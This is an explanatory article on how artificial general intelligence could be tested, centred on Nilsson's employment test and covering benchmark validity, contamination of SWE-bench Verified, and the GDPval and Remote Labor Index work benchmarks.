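# Tests for artificial general intelligence: Nilsson's employment test and other ways of deciding whether AGI has been achieved

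## What makes a definition of AGI a test?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine that matches humans across most mental tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does a single task, such as playing chess or recognising faces, often better than any person. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, and investors, governments and forecasters have reason to want to know when somebody has reached it. Most definitions of AGI are of little help to them, because they describe AGI without explaining how to check whether a given system qualifies.

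The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for AI systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. His examples included managing a mine and planning a battle. The term's later popularity did not come from that paper. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a title. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. The working title had been "Real AI", but Goertzel said in MIRI's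 *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he dropped it because narrow AI is real too. He has never claimed that the new term is very precise. He concedes that no actual intelligence is totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, nearly all of them descriptive, meaning that they name a property such as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Legg and Hutter's own definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Two people can accept it and still disagree about whether any given machine is intelligent, because it leaves open which goals, how wide a range, and how much success. An operational definition states a procedure and a pass mark, so different people applying it should reach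 the same verdict. The extreme case in the collection is from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. His definition settles how to check for intelligence, but it also means nobody can object that the test is a bad one. A useful test of AGI has to be definite enough to apply while still allowing people to argue that it measures the wrong thing.

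### The five parts of a test

To serve as a test, a description of AGI must specify the tasks, the comparator (the human or group of humans the system is compared with), the pass mark, the conditions and the judge. The common formula "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" roughly specifies the comparator and the pass mark, but leaves the tasks, conditions and judge unspecified.

The choice of tasks alone can determine whether a system passes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots that work by predicting text, already beat average human accuracy on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). They therefore satisfy the formula on those tasks. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 LLM benchmarks, found that fewer than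 10% used complete real-world tasks and that 27% drew at least some of their questions from whatever material was easily available. The review gives the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict performance on the same problems with larger numbers.

A comparison with the average human depends heavily on who is included in the average. A system that scores 60% on a medical licensing exam would outscore most adults but might well score lower than most doctors. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review included a human baseline.

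"Better" is just as loose. Suppose people score 60 on each of ten tasks, and a machine scores 95 on nine of them and 10 on the last. The machine's mean is 86.5, so it easily passes a test that requires a higher average but fails one that requires a higher score on every task. Current systems have a similarly jagged profile, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. A pass mark can require generality, a high level of intelligence, or both. Musser observes that machines reached AGI years ago by some older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others.

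Conditions include time, tools, the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and permitted actions. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An examiner who accepts the best of ten attempts will therefore report a much higher score for this model than one who counts single attempts. The test should also set conditions for the people being compared with the model, because an average person does better with a search engine and an afternoon than with a pencil and two minutes.

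A test also needs a way to judge the answers. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored one. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but it works only where there is one right answer. Much cognitive work, such as advising a client or drafting a plan, has no single right answer, so human raters (used in 13.0% of benchmarks) or another language model (17.1%) must judge it. Either can make mistakes or favor answers that only seem good.

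### From a score to a claim

Passing a test that has all five parts is sufficient for AGI if only an AGI could pass. It is necessary if every AGI could pass, so that failure rules a system out. Doing long division is not sufficient, because calculators can do it. Necessity is harder to establish than it looks. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a robot could be highly intelligent with sensors and actuators quite unlike a human body, and that testing it on human problems would then be pointless. Critics and defenders of a test often argue about different conditions. Showing that an intelligent machine could fail the test does not refute someone who claimed only that passing is sufficient.

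Both conditions rest on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues describe how a benchmark starts with a phenomenon, uses a task to stand in for it, scores the task with a metric, and supports a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer, and the metric is an exact match. A flaw in any of these steps can undermine the claim. Of the benchmarks with a defined phenomenon, 47.8% relied on a contested definition, and only 53.4% of all the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

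*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If the benchmarks measure what their labels say, models should rank more similarly on two reasoning benchmarks than on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. For capability benchmarks, however, rankings often agreed about as well across labels as within them. On one widely reported benchmark of social bias, accuracy scores correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias. The labels may explain some of these results, because benchmark papers describe their targets loosely and Desai and colleagues had to assign many of the labels themselves.

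The agreement between rankings may be a sign of general ability. Psychologists infer a general factor in people from similar correlations between test scores. But a ranking compares models with each other, not with people, so a model that comes first in both reasoning and knowledge can still fall short of an ordinary adult in one of them.

If a definition of AGI requires consciousness, no behavioural test can be sufficient, even with better benchmarks. A behavioural test scores only what a system does, so a conscious system and an unconscious one that gave the same answers would get the same marks. Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a replacement for the question "can machines think?", and Gubrud said explicitly that his AGI need not be conscious. Usage has since changed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superhuman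 intelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

### How a good test goes bad: SWE-bench Verified

A test that is sound when it appears can also be worthless two years later. One cause is saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Another is contamination, when test questions or answers appear in a system's training data and inflate its score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general rule that a measure used as a target stops measuring well.

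SWE-bench Verified suffered from all of these to some degree. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before human programmers addressed it, and has to write the change. Hidden tests then check that the change works and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers for each. AI companies soon routinely quoted the score when they released a model.

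By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full set. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be near 84%, only about three points above the leading model's score.

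Some models nevertheless solved problems that they should have been unable to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed knowledge of a parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to probe three systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memories of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identification number. Such probing shows that the material was in the training data, but not how many percentage points it added to scores, and OpenAI gives no figure for this. OpenAI did conclude that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure in training, and it stopped reporting the score. It had an interest in the matter because its own models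 compete on the benchmark, but *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from the outside research organisation Epoch AI, also rates the benchmark "Flawed".

This could have happened without anyone cheating, because the problems came from public code and developers train on public code. Goodhart's law applies once a score appears in every product announcement, because companies then have reason to raise it by any means and little reason to check how their model achieved it.

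OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but soon had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that failed every broken task could not score much above 70%. Part of the explanation for the higher score may be that some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes, so grading errors can raise a score as well as lower it. OpenAI now favours keeping the questions secret, but outsiders cannot rerun a private benchmark as they can a public one, and have to take its results largely on trust. The need for secrecy and the need for outside checking would both be greater for an AGI test that decided a contract or a large sum of money than for a coding benchmark.

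### What a test is for

OpenAI wanted its benchmark to track progress, which is different from determining whether a goal has been reached. In 2005 the computer scientist Paul Cohen, whose search for "good challenges" Wang cites, asked which properties of a test lead researchers to build more capable machines. He argued that the goal should be only slightly beyond what current systems can do, and should get harder as they improve. Scoring should be simple, transparent and if possible automatic, and developers should be able to learn from a failed attempt what went wrong. He also thought a test should accept poor performance but insist on universal coverage. He preferred a program that writes a mediocre five-page report on any subject to one that writes excellent reports on a few.

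By these standards, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" is a poor test even with the missing details specified, because researchers learn nothing from a failure about how to improve the system. They are in some tension with the wish for a verdict, since researchers benefit when the organisers change the rules every year, but a verdict requires a fixed criterion. Robot soccer, one of Cohen's examples, meets both needs because the rules get harder each season while the final goal, to beat the human world champions, stays fixed.

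The main proposals for testing AGI differ most in what they count as achieving it. Nils Nilsson's employment test, proposed in 2005, requires machines to do the jobs that people do for pay, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs they can perform acceptably. In the Turing test, a machine must pass for human to a judge who converses by text with it and a person and tries to tell which is which. Other researchers choose a single task, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, that they expect no narrow system could complete. Researchers who borrow from psychology divide intelligence into the mental abilities found in humans and score a machine on each. Wang is among those who think that all such scores measure skill, and that intelligence is how fast a system acquires new skills. Finally, some thresholds are set in money or in the terms of a contract, so whether a machine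 has met them is a commercial or legal fact that also depends on customers and lawyers.

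## What does Nilsson's employment test require?

To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The fraction of these jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress towards human-level intelligence. Nilsson, an American computer scientist, proposed the test as a replacement for the Turing test in a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their jobs.

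Turing and Nilsson both proposed judging a machine by its behaviour. Turing's test requires the machine to imitate a person, whereas Nilsson, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), cared only whether it can do the useful things that people do. A program that drafts a contract in two seconds would reveal itself to Turing's judge, but neither its speed nor being openly a program would count against it in Nilsson's employment test.

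Nilsson took his jobs from America's Job Bank, an online employment service, and printed a sample of 22, which J. Storrs Hall reproduced in a post for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies. The full list had more than 1,500 jobs, according to *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of slides for a Stanford course. The sample includes geographer, financial examiner, computer programmer, marriage and family counselor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and hand packer. By a rough count, nine of the 22 jobs are manual, another five, such as receptionist and tour guide, usually need someone on the spot, and the remaining eight could be done mostly at a desk. Hall pointed out that some of the jobs take years of training while others are open to almost anyone, and that a housekeeper's work already includes the coffee test, in which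 a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Nilsson was therefore unusually specific about the tasks, but he said much less about the other parts of a test. The comparator is presumably an ordinary competent holder of each job. He named no judge and no conditions. The pass mark is also uncertain. Passing seems to require all the jobs, but elsewhere in the article he wrote that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay" could be automated. He later used a lower figure in an interview with Alexander Kruel, who interviewed AI researchers between 2011 and 2013 (indexed in Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Nilsson took the question to be when AI would be able to do 80% of human jobs, and gave that a 50% chance by 2050.

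The sentence about "most of the tasks" also makes a weaker claim than the test does. It implies that if AI reached human level, machines could do most paid work. To conclude that AGI has been achieved, we need the converse, that any machine or set of machines able to do most paid work must have human-level intelligence. Nilsson's wording leaves that open to doubt, because a large enough collection of narrow programs might also do the work.

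### Could be automated, or has been?

Nilsson amended the test in the same article, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). Nilsson wrote that "we can finesse the matter of whether or not human jobs are actually automated" and check instead whether we have the capability to automate them. His reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Hardly anyone makes whips for horse-drawn carriages now because people bought cars, so an examiner who only counted the jobs that people had stopped doing would wrongly credit machines with automating that work.

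The amendment also guards against the opposite mistake, since an employer may keep people in a job that a machine could do because wages are low, the law requires a person, or the employer hasn't installed the machine yet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of researchers, likewise asks when full automation of labour will be feasible.

Even with the amendment, somebody has to decide which jobs belong on the list. Suppose it starts with 100 jobs and machines learn to do 40 of them, so people stop doing them. Meanwhile, 20 new jobs appear that no machine can do. Machines can now do 40% of the original list and a third of all 120 jobs, but none of the 80 jobs that people still hold. An examiner who updated the list every year from current vacancies could report no progress indefinitely, however capable the machines became. A list fixed in 2005 avoids this, but over time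 more of its jobs become work that nobody wants done. In *The Future of Work*, a later magazine piece, Nilsson expected that machines would be able to do many of the new jobs too, in which case the choice of list would matter less.

The amendment makes the test harder to run. Payroll statistics show roughly whether employers have replaced people with machines, but finding out whether they could requires a trial for each job, with a standard of work and someone to judge it.

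### One system that learns, or a program for every job

Nilsson wanted researchers to pass his test by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do, rather than by writing 1,500 programs (quoted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). Such a system would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning, and people would then teach it.

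Nilsson had been making a related case since *Eye on the Prize* (1995), which described how AI researchers began by aiming for general problem-solving and then moved to what he called performance programs, which are highly competent in one narrow area. He thought the field was about to turn back towards general programs, and that these would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet is still doing the accounts. So Nilsson did not object to narrow software, provided that a general program decides when to use it and can learn a job for which no software exists.

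The test as he wrote it does not require this. It refers to "AI programs" and "machines" in the plural, and its score is the fraction of jobs that they can do together. A collection of 1,500 separate programs, none able to learn, would score 100% if together they could do every job. Muehlhauser describes a similar system, a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow algorithms, and argues that it would lack general intelligence because it could not necessarily transfer what it had learned in one domain to another.

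A defender of the test could plausibly argue that only a general system could get near 100% in practice, because there are too many jobs, and each varies too much between workplaces, for anyone to build the warehouse of narrow programs. The argument is much less plausible for a partial score. One team could score 30% with only narrow programs, and another could score 30% with one educable system, even though the second team would be much closer to AGI.

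Adams and colleagues supply a condition that would close the gap, which is that new tasks must not require reprogramming. They adapted it from "fixed structure for all tasks", the first item in a list of requirements for AGI by the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray. The system may change its own structure as it develops, even drastically, but its programmers may not change it. Their example of a failure is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To use Watson's technology in insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a worker who changes jobs.

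Today the condition would apply to a language model's harness, the software built around the model. A model that does the paralegal's work after reading the firm's handbook has learned the job in roughly Nilsson's sense. But if engineers spend three months writing software to guide it through each kind of filing, some of the competence is theirs. An examiner could check for this by keeping the choice of jobs secret until the developers had finished, and then allowing the system only the training that a new employee would get.

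Nilsson was less certain about the method than about the goal. His 2008 slides list educating simple, "child-like" programs as one of six approaches to human-level AI, alongside imitating the brain and simulating evolution. He said we would have to wait and see which would succeed.

### Later versions of the test

Hall named the proposal the "Nilsson test" in his Foresight post. He also co-wrote the 2012 article by Adams and colleagues that is generally known as the AGI Roadmap, which came out of a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee. The AGI Roadmap adopts Nilsson's aim as its "pragmatic goal", arguing that human intelligence is too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI. Its milestones follow the stages of a child's mental development rather than a growing fraction of jobs, so a system could make a good deal of progress on the roadmap before it was fit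 for any job.

Muehlhauser came closer to a procedure by suggesting a fixed list of "economically important jobs", with a vocational exam for each, and measuring how well machines do on the exams. For a truck driver, these would be the written and driving tests for a US commercial licence. He said the employment test seemed the most demanding of the four operational definitions he considered, and he leaned towards using it for the time being.

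The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes something like a pilot of the idea. A project selected 13 tasks from six occupations, covering reasoning, language, and movement guided by the senses. It asked respondents to two online surveys to rate how well they expected AI and robots to perform each task, but did not test any machines. Respondents thought AI was good at basic language work, such as finding the right term or checking grammar. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they measure opinions, which can be out of date within months.

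A vocational exam that works well for people can be a poor test of a program. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that exams for humans rely on candidates sharing the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner who spends forty minutes with a candidate in good weather does not check whether the candidate would also recognise a pedestrian in the rain, because practically everyone who can see the road can do that. The examiner would need to check this for a machine.

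At the start of 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The judge might, for example, train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, giving feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

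Ng's version fills in much of what Nilsson left out. It has a judge and an explicit comparator, and a candidate that has to learn the job during the test needs something close to Nilsson's educability. Developers cannot tune a model to the task because it is secret, whereas Ng says they do tune models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly. He also thinks companies justify claims of imminent AGI by setting a low bar, and he would welcome a contest that every system failed because it would reduce the hype.

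However, Nilsson does not say how many jobs a machine has to do, and one is too few. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has chosen two jobs to make the goal of AGI concrete. Two jobs are useful for planning research, but passing them would be weak evidence that AGI has been achieved. Suppose a judge draws jobs at random from a long list, and a system can reliably do 90% of them. It has a 90% chance of passing on one job and a 35% chance of passing on ten in a row (0.9¹⁰), but less than a 5% chance of passing on 29 in a row. A run of 29 passes would therefore be fairly strong evidence that a system can do more than 90% of the list. The judge would not need to run 1,500 trials, provided that the jobs are drawn at random and not chosen by the developers.

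### Counting titles, workers or wages

"The fraction of these jobs" could mean at least three things. Suppose a system can do three screen-based jobs from Nilsson's sample perfectly and two other jobs from it not at all. The employment and pay figures below are for the United States in recent years, rounded to the right order of magnitude. The last row includes personal care aides, whom US statistics count together with home health aides.

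| Job | Workers | Average yearly pay | Total wages | Can the system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographer | 1,500 | $95,000 | $0.1 billion | Yes |
| Computer programmer | 120,000 | $100,000 | $12.0 billion | Yes |
| Paralegal | 350,000 | $65,000 | $22.8 billion | Yes |
| Dishwasher | 450,000 | $33,000 | $14.9 billion | No |
| Home health aide | 3,700,000 | $35,000 | $129.5 billion | No |

The system scores 60% by job titles, since it can do three of the five jobs. It scores about 10% by workers, since only 471,500 of the 4.6 million people hold jobs that it can do, and about 19% by wages, because the screen-based jobs pay better. If the sample had left out the home health aide, it would score 75% by job titles, 51% by workers and 70% by wages.

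Nilsson's wording suggests counting job titles, which gives the geographer as much weight as the aide, although there are more than two thousand aides for every geographer. The score would also depend on how clerks draw up the list, since splitting "computer programmer" into five specialities would raise it. Counting workers better measures how much human labour a machine could replace. Wages come closest to economic value, which OpenAI also uses to define AGI ("economically valuable work"), but they depend on scarcity and bargaining power as well as on how much intelligence the job takes. Counting titles has an advantage for deciding whether a system is general, because it rewards variety. A system that could do only the aide's job would score 80% by workers and 20% by titles, and 20% seems to describe its generality better.

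The choice between whole jobs and their component tasks makes as much difference. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. They labelled 70 occupations by hand, 37 of them as automatable, and trained a statistical classifier on those labels to sort 702 occupations. A 2016 OECD working paper by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the US figure at 9%, based on the tasks that individual workers said they did. People with the same job title do different things, and many workers in supposedly automatable occupations spend part of their time on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. Frey and Osborne's estimate didn't account for this variation because they gave everybody in an occupation the same risk.

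Both figures estimate what technology might come to do, so neither is a score on the employment test. They show how much the answer can vary for the same machines. Task-based methods also need a cut-off. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the usual practice of counting an occupation as replaced once the share of its tasks that software can perform passes a "somewhat arbitrary" threshold. If a machine can do eight of a receptionist's ten tasks, the job counts as automatable with a cut-off of 70% but not with one of 90%. Nilsson's test requires the machine to do the job, which on a strict reading means all ten tasks.

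### Objections and replies

Nilsson expected some of his colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, because nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" he replied. "After all, humans do all of those things." This seems to answer the complaint about difficulty, since a test can be valid even if nobody can pass it yet. But humans do all of those things only collectively, and no single person could work as a geographer, a roofer's helper and a marriage counselor as well as doing 1,500 other jobs.

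Muehlhauser concedes that this makes the test a bit "unfair", but replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. An AGI, with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, could presumably train much faster. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the test more about what the machine can learn than what it can already do. Even so, a machine exactly as capable as one bright, versatile person would fail the full test, and many people would still call it AGI. Passing the employment test is therefore stronger evidence that a machine has reached human level than failing is that it hasn't.

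Jobs also change when machines take over part of the work. Bank tellers are the standard example, which the economist Michael Webb recounts in 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*. Cash machines took over handing out money, but tellers still had other things to do. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. A machine that could do all of a teller's job as it was in 1970 might be able to do only part of the job as it is now. The dishwasher on Nilsson's list is a similar case, because in most restaurants the person washing dishes already works with a dishwashing machine and does only the tasks it can't.

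Some evidence suggests that many jobs change in ways that make them easier to automate. *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The same features predicted automation throughout the period, but the jobs changed to have more of those features. A rising score on an up-to-date list could therefore partly reflect jobs becoming easier for machines. Fixing both the list and the job descriptions at a certain date would avoid this, but it would mean testing machines on work that nobody does in quite that way any more.

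For some jobs, customers may want a human no matter how good the machine is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* explains that economists usually define the limits of automation by the kind of task or the human capability it requires, such as social intelligence. A preference for human company is a different kind of limit. If couples want a marriage counselor who has been married, better advice will not satisfy them, and a machine cannot score 100% however intelligent it is. An examiner could leave out such jobs, but would have to decide which ones they are. The examiner could instead hide from clients whether the counselor is a machine and compare the results. That would be fairer to the machine, but it would bring back the disguise that Nilsson wanted to remove.

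Nilsson's test depends heavily on the word "acceptably", which his proposal does not define. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) offers one possible definition. Its instructions for judging whether AI can do a piece of work set an "acceptable professional standard", meaning that a supervisor, client or regulator would be satisfied. The AI has to do the work from start to finish. A person may check the result briefly, as a supervisor would, but the AI fails if the person has to revise it substantially. The instructions also weight each part of a task by the time it takes. If a report takes 50 minutes to write and two emails take five minutes each, an AI that can write only the emails has done 17% of the work, even though it has completed two of the three parts.

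These rules would settle many disputes, but not those about reliability or cost. A home health aide who does everything well on 99 visits but gives the wrong medicine on the hundredth is not acceptable, and a short trial would probably not reveal the error. A robot that washes dishes for $1,000 an hour demonstrates the capability Nilsson asked about, but no restaurant would employ it.

*Digital Labor* criticises the test for counting only visible, paid jobs and ignoring unpaid work, including the unnoticed human labour that goes into AI systems themselves. Leaving out some work is easy to defend, because Nilsson said that jobs are "among" the things people do, and a sample can be informative without covering everything. Still, it is odd that looking after a child counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. Hidden labour is a more serious problem for anyone running the test. If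 people in another country correct a machine's mistakes while it works, the examiner is partly testing them, so the test conditions should forbid this help or at least require the developer to disclose it.

The most common departure from Nilsson's test is to leave out physical work. Including it answers an old complaint about the Turing test. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports that critics found the Turing test too dependent on language and not grounded in the physical world. But failure at manual work is poor evidence of a lack of intelligence, since a person who is paralysed from the neck down cannot wash dishes and may still be a brilliant geographer. A machine may fail because of its gripper. One way to find out would be to have a person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can get the dishes clean with it and the AI can't, the hardware isn't the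 cause of the failure.

Most later versions avoid the question, but in ways that produce very different scores. Ng's test includes only work that a person can do through a computer. The instructions in *Advancing AI Capabilities* include physical work in the total but treat all of it as beyond current AI. If a system could do the eight desk jobs in Nilsson's sample and nothing else, it would score 100% under Ng's choice of tasks and 36% if the other fourteen jobs were also counted.

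## How much human paid work can AI systems do today?

Nobody appears to have run Nilsson's employment test in full, with a trial for each job. Since 2025, several organisations have collected samples of paid work, nearly all of it done on a computer, and compared AI systems' work on them with professionals' work. The two best-known collections appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and the top AI scores at the time were 47.6% on one and 2.5% on the other.

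### GDPval

OpenAI published the first of them, GDPval, in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose 44 occupations, including lawyers, editors and registered nurses, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

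For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, spending more than an hour on each comparison. A model gets credit when a grader ranks its deliverable as equal to or better than the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first at launch with 47.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83.0% for a later model, GPT-5.4.

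Parity is slightly above 50%, because ties count in the machine's favour. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, and the machine and the professional were equally good, each would win 45% and the machine would score 55%. Claude's 47.6% was therefore somewhat below parity, and 83% is above it for any plausible share of ties. Both figures carry some noise, since two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

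Matching an expert is a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably", because employers accept plenty of work that an expert would have done better. In other respects GDPval is easier than a job. The request supplies all the context, and the model isn't expected to ask questions or revise its work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request gave less context. They also left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people, so what remains of a nurse's job is mainly paperwork.

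### The Remote Labor Index

A month later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, released a benchmark of whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the procedure. The researchers gathered 550 past projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files, the finished work, and a record of its cost and hours. The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and their median price was $200. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover.

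Trained evaluators judge whether the AI's files satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a "reasonable client" would accept them. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. At launch the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set the record, 15.8%. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had 41.3% (99 projects) on the leaderboard of 10 November, nearly twice the runner-up's score, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error on that score would be about six percentage points either way.

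The Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months. This fits the figures so far, but a score of 41% can double only once more, because the maximum is 100%.

Better models explain only part of the rise. At launch, Scale AI gave each agent a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July runs, which allowed $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. The agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. An examiner for Nilsson's test would probably allow all of this, since a human freelancer also has good software and can check the work before sending it. But the launch score and the later scores come from different conditions.

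Grading by hand is slow and costly, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. The researchers tuned it on earlier models until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then ran it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client had asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and the model delivered an attractive AI-generated picture with a crude 3D model that did not match it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, a kind of task AI agents are still bad at.

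Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between its human evaluators, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. If the figure dates from the launch, as seems likely, it shows little about how consistently people judge work close to the pass mark, which is now much more common. Epoch AI grades the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page, part of its reviews of benchmarks.

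### Why the two scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | 44 high-wage, mostly digital occupations | 23 categories of freelance work on Upwork |
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240 |
| Mean human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, who see unlabelled work | Trained evaluators, who know which work is the freelancer's |
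| Pass mark | At least as good as the professional's deliverable | At least as good, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83.0% (March 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The pass marks are worded almost identically, so most of the gap must come from the tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points to the instructions. GDPval's requests specify the deliverable in detail, whereas freelance clients write loose briefs and expect the freelancer to work out what they want. A model that is good at following instructions therefore has an advantage on GDPval that it lacks on freelance work.

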